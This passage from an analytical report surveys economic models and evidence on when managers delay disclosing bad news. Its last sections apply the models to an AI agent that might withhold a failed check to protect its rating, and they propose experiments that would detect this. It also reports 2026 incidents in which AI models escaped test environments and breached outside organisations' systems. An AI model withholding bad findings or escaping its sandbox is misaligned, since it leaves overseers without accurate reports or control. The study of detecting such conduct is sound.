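Managers also delay disclosure again if faults can resolve on their own. A manager with a temporary fault may hide it even at an expected loss, hoping that the asset recovers before anyone finds out. No manager then discloses a fault until the price drops below the expected penalty. In the example with a penalty of 1.5, the price must drop below 0.6.

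### Who looks for concealment, and how long it lasted

In one extension, Marinovic and Varas make the chance of getting caught depend on a whistle-blower, who chooses how hard to investigate, at a cost k per unit of effort and for a reward b. The whistle-blower starts investigating once the silence price has dropped to 1 − k/b. If the reward is five times the cost, investigation starts at a price of 0.8, and in the long run 20% of silent firms are hiding a fault. The share can't fall to zero, because then nobody would investigate.

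Raising the penalty alone does not reduce concealment here. If the penalty doubles while the reward stays the same, the whistle-blower needs only half the effort to keep managers indifferent, and concealment remains at 20% (unless the whistle-blower was already working at full capacity). A bigger reward reduces concealment. Where the reward is a share of the penalty, as under some American whistle-blower laws, raising the penalty also raises the reward.

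In another extension, the penalty grows with the time the manager has hidden the fault. Managers then no longer need to randomise, and each discloses after the same fixed delay from the day the fault appeared. If the penalty in the earlier example starts at zero and grows by 2 a year, and confessing costs nothing, whether prompt or late, the delay is about ten months. A court can apply such a rule only if it can establish when the manager learned of the fault, which is harder if the evidence is undated.

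Penalties can also cause disclosures to cluster. When a patent is about to expire, the drug it protects is worth less, so a manager gains less by hiding a side effect, but the penalty for hiding it does not change. Marinovic and Varas therefore predict that firms will release bad news in clusters shortly before expiry. In their example of a three-year patent, managers disclose nothing for the first 1.3 years, disclose at random until about 2.5 years, and then disclose every side effect immediately. With a one-year patent, immediate disclosure starts after less than half a year. Longer patents would therefore delay news of side effects, though Marinovic and Varas said in 2016 that this prediction was untested.

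### Damages that have the opposite effect

Heavier penalties for withholding information can reduce disclosure. Dye (2015), in *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure*, returns to the static model and lets buyers collect damages if a fact-finder discovers that the seller withheld information. Damages are proportional to the buyer's overpayment. In a wide range of cases, raising the damages or the chance of detection makes the seller disclose less.

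If the expected damages are half of the overpayment, a seller who hides bad news still keeps the other half. The damages therefore don't change which sellers profit from hiding at any given silence price. But buyers now know they will get some money back if deceived, so they will pay more when the seller is silent. The higher silence price leads more sellers to hide bad news.

In the uniform example with a 90% chance of being informed, the threshold without damages is 0.240. It rises to 0.299 if expected damages are half of the overpayment and to 0.42 if they are nine-tenths. Hiding bad news stops being profitable only when expected damages exceed the whole overpayment.

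The two models give different results mainly because they assume different penalties. In Marinovic and Varas, the penalty is a fixed amount, so it stays the same even when the price has fallen and the manager has little left to gain from hiding bad news. The manager bears this penalty, and it doesn't raise what investors pay for the shares. In Dye's model, damages shrink along with the gain from hiding, and they insure the buyer. A regulator who wants earlier disclosure should therefore prefer fining managers to compensating investors, at least if compensation covers only part of the loss.

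Gietzmann and Ostaszewski (2024), in *Damages and Materiality*, discuss an intermediate case from Schantl and Wagenhofer, in which managers who withhold news also risk a fixed loss of reputation. Managers then disclose good news and very bad news, and withhold news in between. If the reputational loss outweighs the insurance effect, raising damages no longer reduces disclosure.

In their own model, managers receive news at random times between two mandatory reports. Investors can claim damages only for the part of a price fall that they had not already come to expect from the managers' continued silence. As long as managers disclose selectively, higher damages raise the disclosure threshold, as in Dye's model. But higher damages can also lead managers to give up selective disclosure and report everything they learn. Requiring a larger price fall before investors can sue makes this switch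 happen earlier, so a standard that is more lenient toward managers can go together with more disclosure.

### Compulsory reports on known dates

A compulsory report limits how long a manager can hide bad news, but need not make the manager volunteer it sooner. *Dynamic Information Acquisition and Optimal Disclosure Frequency* (Lee and Marinovic, 2023) models a firm that is either good or bad, whose manager learns which at a random time. The manager announces good news at once and withholds bad news until the next compulsory report. If the manager still knows nothing by then, the report reveals this, and investors return to their initial belief.

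Suppose good and bad firms are equally likely and news takes three months to arrive on average. After a silent quarter, investors think there is a 27% chance the firm is good. If the quarterly report then shows that the manager has received no news, their estimate returns to 50%. Bad news that arrives during a quarter comes 1.7 months before the report on average. With annual reports, the average gap would be 9.2 months.

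The frequency of compulsory reports affects how hard managers look for news. Managers in this model can pay to learn faster. They do so after a period of silence, when investors have become too pessimistic, because they can publish a good finding and hide a bad one. Just before a compulsory report, they no longer gain from searching. If a manager learns nothing, investors return to their starting belief. If the manager learns something, it must be reported whether it is good or bad, which on average leaves investors with the same belief. Lee and Marinovic find that managers therefore stop searching shortly before the report is due. More frequent reports shorten the time that managers can hide bad news, but can also leave them with less news to report.

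They can also weaken a manager's reason to improve the firm, since investors are less likely to learn of the improvement. The best interval depends on the balance of these effects. According to *On the Optimal Frequency of Mandatory Disclosure* (2024), a later version of the model, reports should be most frequent for firms with very low or very high profitability, and more frequent reports may crowd out voluntary disclosure and lower investment.

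In *The Kind of Silence*, managers volunteer bad news between reports. They can be candid, reporting every observation, or sparing, reporting only those above a threshold. If investors believe that a manager is candid, they take silence to mean that nothing has happened, and the price doesn't fall. This rewards candour, but a candid manager also has to announce bad observations as they come.

Managers may start out candid and disclose more sparingly as the compulsory report approaches, because less time remains to benefit from the reward for candor. They switch sooner when news arrives more often, and doubling the arrival rate at least halves the candid period. If news is rare enough, managers can remain candid throughout.

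In the model, managers can also disclose sparingly at first and candidly later, sometimes for the same firm under the same conditions. Because either pattern fits the model, it is hard to test. The model also assumes that managers report promptly or not at all and keep no evidence of what they withheld. As in the random-walk model, a manager who could produce an old observation later would have less reason to be candid now.

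### A designer who releases bad news first

All these senders want others to think well of them. Knoepfle and Salmi (2024), in *Dynamic Evidence Disclosure*, instead study a designer who wants people deciding when to adopt a new technology, such as a medical treatment, to do as well as possible as a group. Evidence about the technology comes only from those who have already adopted it, so everyone would like others to go first. The designer controls when this evidence becomes public but can't fake it.

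In this model, the best policy is to release bad news immediately and hold good news back until a fixed date. People are optimistic enough to adopt without further evidence, so bad news can stop them from adopting, while good news mostly affects when they adopt. For someone who plans to wait thirty days, bad news is as useful on day 29 as on day 5, since either is early enough to keep them from adopting by mistake. Good news is more valuable on day 5, because they can start benefiting sooner. The appeal of waiting is therefore that good news might come early, so delaying it leads people to adopt sooner. Earlier adoption produces evidence faster, including the bad news that protects those who come later.

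Silence is good news under this policy, as it can be under the threat of litigation. Suppose people initially think there is a 70% chance that the treatment works. If it doesn't work, there is a 50% chance that bad evidence appears by day 30, so thirty days of silence raise their estimate to 82%. This happens without any penalty because the designer has promised to publish bad news and keeps the promise.

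The promise about good news is harder to keep. Once the evidence exists, publishing it would help everyone who is still waiting, so a designer free to reconsider would publish it. Commitment is valuable here because the policy changes how quickly people adopt, and so how much anyone learns. Commitment had no value to the sender in the static model, because disclosure there costs nothing and can't raise the receiver's average belief. Without penalties, the managers in Marinovic and Varas's model would gain by committing never to disclose, since they would save the cost of proof.

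Knoepfle and Salmi compare their policy with the rules for some confirmatory clinical trials. Investigators must report adverse effects immediately, but they publish the evidence of benefit only when the trial ends. Doctors' duty of care to patients is enough to justify immediate reporting. In their model, hiding adverse effects would not help even a designer who cared only about adopters' overall welfare, although prompt reports may encourage some people to wait.

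## Evidence from companies and laboratory experiments

The models predict how long a sender waits after learning something. Researchers, like investors, can see when a company announces bad news but not when its managers learned it. In IR Impact's *IR Papers* (2011), the accounting researcher Dain Donelson, who studied earnings warnings and shareholder lawsuits, concedes that "we can't observe when the company got the bad news". If a company warns investors in the last week of a quarter, its managers may have learned the news two months earlier or the day before.

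### Estimating concealment from the pattern of silence

Structural estimation gets around this by assuming that managers behave as a model describes and then looking for the parameters that best fit the data. Marinovic (2020), in *Estimating Disclosure Models*, starts with Dye's one-date model and normally distributed values. Each probability p of being informed leads to one disclosure threshold, and so to one frequency of silence. A researcher who knows how often firms are silent can therefore work backwards to p. With the threshold z measured in standard deviations from the average value, the two equations are

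frequency of silence = (1 − p) + p · Φ(z)

z = −p · φ(z) / [(1 − p) + p · Φ(z)]

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and φ(z) is its density at z. The average and the spread of the firm's values drop out, so the researcher doesn't need to know them. Solving for three frequencies of silence gives:

| Frequency of silence | Managers who are informed | Informed managers who withhold | Silent managers who are informed |
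|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 91% | 17% | 63% |
| 46% | 76% | 29% | 47% |
| 70% | 49% | 39% | 28% |

Managers of firms that are rarely silent withhold less, but their silence is more suspicious when it happens.

The calculation assumes that managers act strategically. If a candid manager had no information to disclose 46% of the time, the calculation in the middle row would still count almost half of those silences as concealment. A convincing estimate therefore needs more than one number from the data.

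The length of a firm's silence also helps indicate whether it is concealing news. Marinovic points out that a firm is more likely to disclose this year if it disclosed last year, which would not happen if each year were an independent repeat of the one-date game. In his dynamic model, managers can stay informed or uninformed for several periods. In his illustration, an uninformed manager has a 50% chance of still being uninformed in the next period, and an informed one has a 20% chance of becoming uninformed. If managers care only about the current price, the first silence after a disclosure is concealment 51% of the time, the second 39% and the third 36%. Long silences suggest that the manager is uninformed, because an informed manager gets fresh news each period and would eventually have had something good to report.

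Bertomeu, Ma and Marinovic (2020), in *How often do managers withhold information?*, use companies' annual forecasts of their own earnings to estimate a dynamic model with persistent information. They find that managers face "disclosure frictions", such as having no information, 35% of the time. Informed managers withhold what they know 17% of the time. When managers disclose nothing, there is a 24% chance that they are informed.

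These figures are consistent with one another. Managers are informed in 65% of periods and withhold in 17% of those, or 11% of all periods. Adding the 35% of periods with frictions gives silence in 46% of periods, so about 24% of silences are strategic. For the same amount of silence, the one-date model implies that nearly twice as many silences are strategic, as the middle row of the table shows. Persistence probably accounts for much of the difference.

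### Why a later estimate is higher

Bertomeu, Marinovic and colleagues (2022), in *The dynamics of concealment*, fit another model, in which managers build reputations over time, to the earnings forecasts of US public companies. They find that 80% of firms manage information strategically and that managers know more than investors in roughly half of all periods. They estimate the rate of concealment at about 40%.

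The 40% and the earlier 17% may not be shares of the same thing. Strategic firms make up 80% of the total and have news half the time, so if 40% were a share of all periods, they would have to conceal everything they learned. More plausibly, 40% is the share of periods with news in which a strategic manager hides it. The one-date model supports this reading. With half of managers informed and one firm in five always candid, strategic managers who have news withhold it 41% of the time. Concealment would then occur in about 16% of all periods, compared with 11% in the 2020 estimate, so the gap between the two estimates is smaller than it appears.

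Part of the remaining gap may come from the data. The later figures imply that firms are silent about two-thirds of the time, while the earlier ones imply 46%, which suggests that the samples or the definitions of silence differ.

The assumptions also matter, since including candid firms in a model makes silence look more innocent and lets strategic firms hide more. The dynamic model in Marinovic's slides also assumes that each period's news is unrelated to the last and that withheld news never comes out in other ways, such as through a compulsory earnings report. He calls both assumptions strong and notes that the later four-author model relaxes them. If bad years tend to follow bad years, a manager may be hiding news throughout a long silence, even though a simpler model would imply that the manager had none.

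The two papers also differ on how much withholding raises investors' uncertainty. Bertomeu and colleagues (2020) put the increase in uncertainty about earnings at 3%, while Bertomeu and colleagues (2022) put the increase in market uncertainty at just under 8%, which they consider sizable. Both effects are smaller than the amount of concealment might suggest, because investors also learn from silence. Bertomeu and colleagues (2020) also find that investors' suspicion of silence reduces strategic withholding by a third.

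Both papers show how often managers withhold a period's news, but neither estimates the delay in days or weeks. The findings are therefore more relevant to Dye's model than to the release dates in the model of Acharya and colleagues.

### Price falls as a sign of delay

Kothari, Shu and Wysocki (2009), in *Do Managers Withhold Bad News?*, use share price reactions to test whether managers delay disclosure. If managers release good news as it arrives but hold bad news until it accumulates past some threshold, a typical bad announcement contains more news than a typical good one and should move the price further. Kothari and colleagues find this asymmetry and conclude that managers, on average, delay bad news.

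*The Effect of News*, a short academic review of the paper, describes how Kothari and colleagues measured price movements around changes in dividends and managers' earnings forecasts. They tested four rival explanations before settling on delay. The asymmetry shrank after Regulation Fair Disclosure, a 2000 US rule that stopped companies from telling favoured investors first.

That decline may have occurred because the rule led managers to disclose bad news sooner, or because it stopped them from leaking good news, so that more of the price rise came on the day of the announcement. In the second case, the asymmetry would shrink even if managers held back bad news for as long as before. The asymmetry could also arise without any delay if managers volunteer only large pieces of bad news and leave small ones for the regular report.

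Forecasts are also hard to study because companies now most often issue them together with their earnings, so investors receive two pieces of news at once. *Bundled forecasts in empirical accounting research* (Rogers and Van Buskirk, 2013) shows that the usual measure of the news in such a forecast, good or bad, contains material errors. These errors are related to variables that researchers often study, so a larger sample would not remove them.

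The large price falls that follow profit warnings are hard to reconcile with the simplest theory, the fixed-value model, in which a manager never volunteers news that lowers the share price because silence would have kept it higher. IR Impact's *Bring on the profit warnings* (2017) describes research by Dayanandan and colleagues on almost 2,000 US warnings from 1995 to 2010. On the day of the announcement, the share price fell by 14% during economic expansions and 10.7% during contractions, after adjusting for market movements. Dayanandan attributes the larger fall in expansions to investors not expecting warnings in good times.

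Managers who issue profit warnings must have some reason beyond the current share price. The most obvious is that the compulsory earnings report is only weeks away, so silence would only delay the fall in price. They may also fear lawsuits. Kellogg Insight's *Managing Managers' Reputations* describes a model by Beyer and Dye in which disclosing a poor forecast lowers the current share price but earns the manager a reputation for being forthcoming. Profit warnings are therefore a poor test of models in which managers care only about the share price and nothing will force the news out.

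### Clustered warnings

Acharya and colleagues built their theory partly to explain an asymmetry in company announcements. In their summary of the evidence, earnings warnings cluster within industries and come sooner when market conditions are poor, but good news does not cluster. If firms simply learned things at the same time, as Dye and Sridharan assume, good news should cluster too.

Tse and Tucker (2010), in *Within-industry timing of earnings warnings*, provide the most direct test. They use duration analysis, which follows firms that have not yet warned and estimates how their chance of warning changes once their peers have done so. They find that firms warn sooner after their peers warn. They then try to rule out two other causes of this clustering: common shocks, which would give all the firms bad news at about the same time, and information transfer, in which one firm's warning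 carries news about the others. They conclude that the clustering is mainly herding, in which managers warn just after several competitors so that they seem less to blame for the shortfall.

This explanation differs from that of Acharya and colleagues. In their model, a peer's warning prompts a firm to disclose bad news because it lowers investors' opinion of a firm that stays silent, which is a form of information transfer. If Tse and Tucker have successfully removed that effect, their result shows firms clustering for a reason outside the model. Herding also predicts the asymmetry, since a manager with good results doesn't want to share the credit. The evidence on warnings therefore supports the claim that managers choose when to disclose, but gives less support to the option to wait in particular.

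The tests also can't fully rule out that firms learned their news at the same time. Firms in an industry often close their books at the same time and sell to the same customers, and statistical controls for common shocks capture only the shocks that researchers can measure.

Lateness is easier to measure for scheduled earnings reports, because investors can predict the usual date. In *Time Will Tell*, Johnson and So (2019) use data on earnings calendars and find that firms that schedule their report later than expected announce worse news than those that schedule it earlier. Investors can therefore learn something from the date before the report comes out. But bad results may also take longer to prepare and audit, so a late date doesn't necessarily mean that managers wanted to wait.

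Mukherjee, Wang and Okur (2025) link slow reporting of bad news to highly able managers, in a paper summarised by emlyon business school. The paper is about how cautiously firms keep their accounts, so it bears only indirectly on voluntary announcements.

### Experiments on trust in silence

In a laboratory, the experimenter knows when each sender became informed. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tests unraveling when everyone knows that the sender is informed. The sender sees a secret number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and either reports it truthfully or says nothing. The receiver then guesses the number. The receiver earns more for an accurate guess, and the sender earns more for a high one. A rational sender should report every number except perhaps 1, and a rational receiver should take silence to mean 1.

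In the main sessions, Jin and colleagues had 324 people play 45 rounds each. Senders reported a 4 or a 5 more than 90% of the time and a 3 more than 80% of the time. They reported a 2 only 44.5% of the time and a 1 only 11%.

Receivers who got no feedback between rounds guessed about 2.3 on average after silence. A sender with a 2 could therefore expect a higher guess by staying silent. The senders seem to have understood this, since their stated beliefs about receivers' guesses were correct on average. When receivers learned the true number after every round, their average guess after silence dropped to 1.9, and a sender with a 2 did better by reporting it.

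Receivers made the same mistake when the numbers ran from 1 to 10. The hidden numbers averaged 2.6, but receivers' guesses averaged 3.4. A receiver who drew no inference from silence would have guessed 5.5, so the average guess was a little over a quarter of the way from the truth to complete naivety. Individual receivers differed widely. In the version with five numbers, most were estimated to be either almost completely naive or hardly naive at all.

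The experiment has only one date per round, but its result has a large implication for delay. In the uniform example with news arriving after ten days on average, suppose the receiver gives three-quarters of the weight to the correct inference from silence and one-quarter to the original average of 0.5. The silence value still falls over time, so senders still disclose as soon as disclosing is no worse than silence. The release dates become:

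| Value | Release date with a rational receiver | Release date with a receiver who is one-quarter naive |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | day 8 | day 11 |
| 0.3 | day 17 | day 25 |
| 0.25 | day 22 | day 35 |
| 0.2 | day 28 | never |

The silence value now never falls below 0.2, even though every sender eventually learns the news. Moderate misplaced trust lengthens the shorter delays by a few days and keeps the worst news hidden permanently.

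Feedback should shorten these delays, but it is scarce in many settings where the delays matter. Jin and colleagues point to house and car purchases, which people make too rarely to learn much from. They found no significant improvement over the rounds when people got no feedback and stayed in the same role.

Share prices may reflect less naivety than student guesses do. IR Impact's *Is there a good way to bury bad news?* (2013) describes an analysis of 25 years of 8-K filings, the reports that US companies make after important events, excluding those about earnings. Managers clearly timed the filings strategically, but the researchers found no evidence that investors overlooked the news or reacted too little to it. This finding concerns only news that is already out, so even investors who read every filing could still be too trusting of a company that has filed nothing.

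### Candid senders and outside signals

In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026), the sender sees the true state and N signals about it, and can disclose up to K of these signals. The six treatments combine K of 1 or 3 with N equal to K, 10 or 50.

When senders could show all their signals, they often concealed unfavourable ones, as in earlier experiments. When they had many more signals than they could show, they almost never stayed silent, because they nearly always had a favourable one to show. Receivers were too optimistic in every treatment, and their errors were similar in size whether senders had concealed evidence or selected it. A rule that forces senders to disclose as many signals as they can show would therefore have little effect when they have many more to choose from.

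Farina and colleagues also found a minority of senders whom they call "deception averse". When the true state was low, these senders withheld high signals that would have misled the receiver. Their behaviour gives some support to models in which some managers are candid, like the one in five firms that Bertomeu and colleagues (2022) do not classify as strategic. Candid managers can also make silence more credible, which helps those who are hiding something.

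In another experiment, *When Public Signals Backfire* (Chen and Jin, 2026) shows receivers a public signal correlated with the sender's information. As the signal becomes more favourable, senders disclose less, and receivers' guesses after silence rise towards the signal. The signal can reduce disclosure so much that receivers end up knowing less than they would without it. This loss is largest at intermediate correlations, where the signal moves beliefs but is too noisy to replace what the sender would have disclosed.

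The option to wait is also most valuable at intermediate correlations, but a sender who uses it is waiting for news that has not yet arrived. In Chen and Jin's experiment, receivers are partly naive and already have the public signal. The experiment supports the idea that good outside news protects a silent sender, but it does not test whether senders wait for such news.

### An experiment on timing itself

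None of these experiments had senders choose when to disclose. Some older experiments included senders who might have no information. Jin and colleagues cite two, by King and Wallin and by Dickhaut and co-authors, but note that both used asset auctions, which can introduce their own biases.

Dong and Huang (2026) registered an experiment that comes closer, *An Experimental Study of Dynamic Disclosure Games*. They planned 36 sessions of 10 people across six treatments for April 2026. Their registry entry dates from March and lists no data or paper.

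Two of the treatments are one-date games like Dye's, in which the sender draws a ball from an urn. One urn holds 15 green, 15 red and 70 white balls, and the other holds 35 green, 35 red and 30 white. If green means the state is 100, red means it is 0 and white leaves both equally likely, a rational receiver should guess 41 after silence with the first urn and 23 with the second. The planned sample is large enough to detect a difference of about 12 points.

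In the main treatments, the sender can disclose after each of two stages. In one treatment, the sender draws from the second urn only after drawing green from the first. Showing the green ball early reveals that the sender is about to get a second piece of evidence, so any later silence will look worse. In theory, early disclosure harms the sender, and the experiment will measure how often people do it anyway. It would test the idea that early disclosure raises suspicion about a second finding, but two stages are too few to show the long delays and falling threshold of the fixed-value model.

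### When one announcement sets off a search

In the summer of 2026, several AI developers disclosed in quick succession that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI projects. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained access to three organisations' real systems. CNN reported a similar case at Meta in August, and The Indian Express one at Google in September. On 10 September, OpenAI told the responsible Australian agency about the June breach of the Medicare portal.

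OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own logs, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic discloses that Claude hacked three organizations during internal tests* (2026) and the software developer and blogger Willison (2026). Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents involving six of them. This explains the timing more simply than the clustering that Acharya and colleagues describe, in which firms that already hold bad news release it after a rival's bad news comes out, though the dates alone could suggest either.

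The dates fit this account. IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* traces the earliest cases to April. Anthropic suspended its cybersecurity tests on 23 July and on 27 July notified the three organisations, two of which had not noticed anything. If the review began after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic notified them within six days of starting it and published three days later. Nearly all of the time since April would then have passed before Anthropic knew of the cases, leaving little room for deliberate delay.

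This explanation violates the clustering model's assumption that a firm's own information arrives independently of the public news. It holds that the public news led firms to look for the information, which would produce a burst of bad announcements even if every company reported what it found immediately.

The account comes from Anthropic, and outsiders can't check when anyone there first saw the relevant logs. A rival's disclosure may also have made Anthropic's less embarrassing, as in Tse and Tucker's explanation of earnings warnings. But there is no evidence that Anthropic knew earlier and waited, and the sequence of events can be explained without assuming that it did.

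Anthropic encouraged other developers to carry out similar reviews, so later announcements may also have come from reviews. The Medicare case partly fits, since the review that uncovered it also followed the July incident, but this doesn't explain why Australia heard only in September. For Meta and Google, the order of the announcements alone doesn't show whether they were still searching or waiting to disclose.

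News can also come from someone other than the developer. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during the institute's tests. Counting that report as another voluntary disclosure by a developer would overstate how much such disclosures cluster.

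Searches may also cause some clusters of earnings warnings. A bank manager who reads about a competitor's bad loans has good reason to recheck the bank's own. Controlling for common shocks would not remove this effect, because the two banks' loans may have gone bad at different times and the competitor's warning prompted the manager to check.

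## When the theory applies to an AI agent in the middle of a task

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a long task largely unsupervised, running programs and reading their output. Suppose an engineer gives one twelve hours to move a company's billing records into a new database. At some point, a check shows the agent how sound the transfer is. The agent can report the result at once, keep it for the final summary, or not report it at all.

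The agent is the sender and the engineer is the receiver. Economists built the disclosure models with managers and investors in mind, so applying them to this agent is this report's extrapolation, as are all the calculations for the twelve-hour task. Some of the models' assumptions hold for agents only under certain conditions.

### Which assumptions carry over

The theory applies only if the engineer cannot tell whether the agent has learned anything yet. An engineer who reads only the agent's messages cannot tell. But agents leave more records than managers do, because the software that runs them usually logs every command and its output, and anyone with the log can find the minute when a failed check reached the agent. OpenAI (2025) explains in its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, that some of its models reason in a hidden message, which users and outside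 developers see at most in summary. OpenAI may therefore be able to see when the agent learned something even if the engineer cannot. Even a complete log shows only when the evidence arrived, which may be well before the agent recognised what it meant.

The theory also requires that the agent be able to prove what it found. It can prove a failed check that the engineer can rerun, but not a judgment that the new database will be too slow next year. Good results are harder to prove than bad ones, because one failed check establishes a fault, but a fault can remain however many checks pass. If the agent can run many checks and show only those that passed, the experiments on selected evidence are a better guide than Dye's model.

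In the theory, the sender may withhold information but may not lie. OpenAI's Model Spec forbids both lying and "lying by omission", which means deliberately withholding something that would materially change the user's understanding. The theory would not apply to an agent that always obeyed this rule, because it would never hold back bad news, or to an agent that invented test results, because it would be lying. The theory fits an agent that avoids false statements more reliably than it avoids omissions. OpenAI concedes that its models in use do not yet fully match the Spec.

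Finally, the theory assumes that the agent gains from the engineer's good opinion. If training rewarded runs that graders rated highly, behaviour that protects the rating will have become more common, whatever the agent wants. OpenAI tells its models to pursue no goals beyond those their instructions entail, and rules out self-preservation and evading shutdown, but these instructions don't guarantee that training produced a model that follows them. The assumption fails if graders reward the agent more for admitting faults than they penalise it for the faulty work.

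The fixed-value model also assumes that the quality of the work never changes, which is plainly false if the agent can repair it.

### The twelve-hour task in numbers

Suppose the quality of the transfer is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the agent learns it at a random time, with a constant arrival rate and an average wait of six hours. The formula for release dates under constant arrival then gives 12 · ln((1 − x)/x) hours for a transfer of quality x below one half.

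| Hour | Probability that the agent has learned the quality | Threshold and silence value | Runs with no report so far | Silent runs in which the agent knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 39% | 0.44 | 78% | 22% |
| 6 | 63% | 0.38 | 61% | 39% |
| 9 | 78% | 0.32 | 47% | 53% |
| 12 | 86% | 0.27 | 37% | 63% |

An agent that knows the quality is 0.4 reports it by hour 4.9, and one that knows it is 0.3 reports it by hour 10.2. An agent that knows it is 0.2 would not report it until hour 16.6, more than four hours after the run has ended, so the engineer doesn't find out in time. In 86% of runs with a transfer that poor, the agent knows the quality by the end and hasn't reported it. Across transfers of every quality, 23% of runs end with the agent withholding what it knows.

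This calculation assumes that the engineer draws the right conclusion from silence. If the engineer instead gives a quarter of the weight to the original average of 0.5, roughly as some laboratory receivers did, the final threshold is 0.33 and a transfer of quality 0.3 also goes unreported.

An agent that learns faster is less able to stay silent about a low quality and have the engineer assume it hasn't learned anything yet. If the agent takes three hours on average to learn the quality, the final threshold is 0.12, and it discloses a quality of 0.2 at hour 8.3. This happens only if the engineer knows how fast the agent learns, because the threshold depends on what the engineer infers from silence. If developers deploy a more perceptive agent and engineers keep judging it by the old one, the disclosure times don't change.

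These dates also assume that the engineer's opinion matters to the agent throughout the run, perhaps because the engineer might step in and stop it. If only the final rating counts, the agent loses nothing by waiting, since a finding of 0.6 earns the same rating whether it is reported at hour two or hour twelve. The agent still reports findings above 0.27 by the end, but the model no longer determines when. If the engineer's opinion matters throughout, agents have reported in 39% of runs by hour six and in 63% by hour twelve, but if only the final rating counts, all of those reports may come at hour twelve.

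Any small advantage of waiting, such as the chance to improve the work first or avoiding the trouble of contacting someone, is then enough to make the agent wait. The engineer may lose even if the final rating is perfectly accurate, because the agent has spent hours building on a transfer it knew to be mediocre. Many tasks probably resemble this case more than the other, since grading finished work is simpler than grading the agent's candour at every hour.

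### Innocent reasons for a late report

An agent may report late because it noticed late. In the example, 14% of agents still haven't learned the quality when the run ends.

The agent may also have tried to fix the problem first, which is often what the engineer would want. Suppose a repair attempt takes an hour, and bringing in a person takes two hours, one of waiting and one of that person's time. Trying the repair first takes one hour if it works and three if it fails, so it is the better choice when the chance of success is more than half. But the same delay also suits an agent that is protecting its rating. Managers in Marinovic and Varas's model likewise hide faults that may be temporary.

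Interrupting people also has drawbacks. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, list three: the person has to switch attention, the work stops until they answer, and too many questions reduce their confidence in the agent. They studied questions about missing instructions, but a report of bad news interrupts a person in the same way.

To see how agents handle these drawbacks, Pu and colleagues removed necessary details from tasks and gave agents a tool for questioning a simulated user. In one test, they ran Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, three times on each of 100 such tasks and varied what they told it about the user. It asked 266 questions when told the user was a supervisor waiting to answer, and 124 when told the user was a busy executive. Being able to ask raised its average progress score by 26 points with the supervisor and by 17 with the executive.

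Besides indicating how valuable the user's time was, the two descriptions included instructions. The first was not to guess, and the second was to interrupt only to prevent a factual failure, so part of the difference is obedience. Still, the test shows that an agent's silence can depend heavily on what someone has told it about the user. It also depends on the model. In runs where the agent asked something, an automated judge found that GPT-5.2 asked unnecessary questions in 38% of its runs, while Gemini 3 Flash asked too little in 31% of its runs. An overseer who doesn't know how readily a model asks questions can't tell how suspicious to be of its silence.

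Keeping quiet because of the third item in the list, that questions would lower the user's confidence in the agent, is partly self-serving. The agent is protecting the user's opinion of it, which is the sender's motive in the disclosure models.

The explanations lead to different predictions, inferred here from the models and from the costs above:

| Reason for the late report | Problems reported last | What the log shows in the meantime | What would bring the report forward |
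|---|---|---|---|
| The agent has not noticed | Those that are hard to spot | New work built on the faulty part | Clearer evidence |
| It is attempting a repair | Those that look fixable | Repair attempts | A limit on repair time |
| It is sparing the person | Minor ones | A note of the problem, saved for the summary | A person who is free to answer |
| It is protecting its rating | The worst ones | Signs that it knows, and updates that leave the problem out | A rating that does not depend on the finding |

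The severity of the fault best distinguishes the last two rows. An agent trying to spare the engineer needless interruptions would interrupt for a transfer of quality 0.2 and leave one of quality 0.45 for the summary. An agent following the fixed-value model would report the 0.45 transfer by hour 2.4 and never mention the 0.2 transfer. But severe faults are also easier to notice and may be harder to repair, so a fair comparison would use only runs in which the log shows that the agent had recognised the fault.

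Unlike a researcher who studies companies, a developer can plant a failing check four hours into a task, rerun the task hundreds of times, and separately vary the size of the fault, whether the engineer is available, and what the rating is based on. If the agent reports the same fault sooner once the rating no longer depends on that fault, neither a delay in noticing it nor the burden of interrupting the engineer can explain the difference.

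### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI's October 2025 Spec asks models to weigh the harm a wrong assumption could do against the inconvenience of a question. A model should usually attempt the task and say what further information would help. Before a complex task, the model and the user should share a clear understanding of how far the model may act alone, including when it must pause for approval. If it can't finish within those limits, it should notify the user. It should be open about anything a reasonable user might find surprising or consequential, giving the main points first and a fuller audit trail on request. If it breaks a rule or instruction it is under, it must stop immediately and alert a human.

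Only the last of these rules requires an immediate report. A poor transfer caused by an honest mistake need not break any instruction. An agent that discovers it at hour two and describes it fully at hour twelve has arguably told the user everything, so a cluster of reports at the end is compatible with the ban on omission. OpenAI's rules on side effects would favour an earlier report in some cases, since they require models to minimise irreversible effects and unpleasant surprises. For example, an agent about to delete the old billing records should first report any evidence it has that the new ones are faulty.

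OpenAI published an updated Model Spec on 29 October 2026 (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). The new version is organised around five values, including honesty, which covers being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). Under a new section on human oversight, the model should make errors and risks visible and not evade monitoring, correction or shutdown (Cornelißen, *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, 2026).

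The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, adds that models should flag any evidence of misalignment or compromised oversight, and any disagreement with decisions. OpenAI also now lets users override its rule on side effects, which nobody could override before, and Mowshowitz regrets the change. He complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. One hard case is whether to interrupt someone two hours into a task over a fault that may be fixable an hour later. Mowshowitz says that Anthropic's equivalent document, its constitution for Claude, relies more on character than on rules of action.

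### Asking the agent directly

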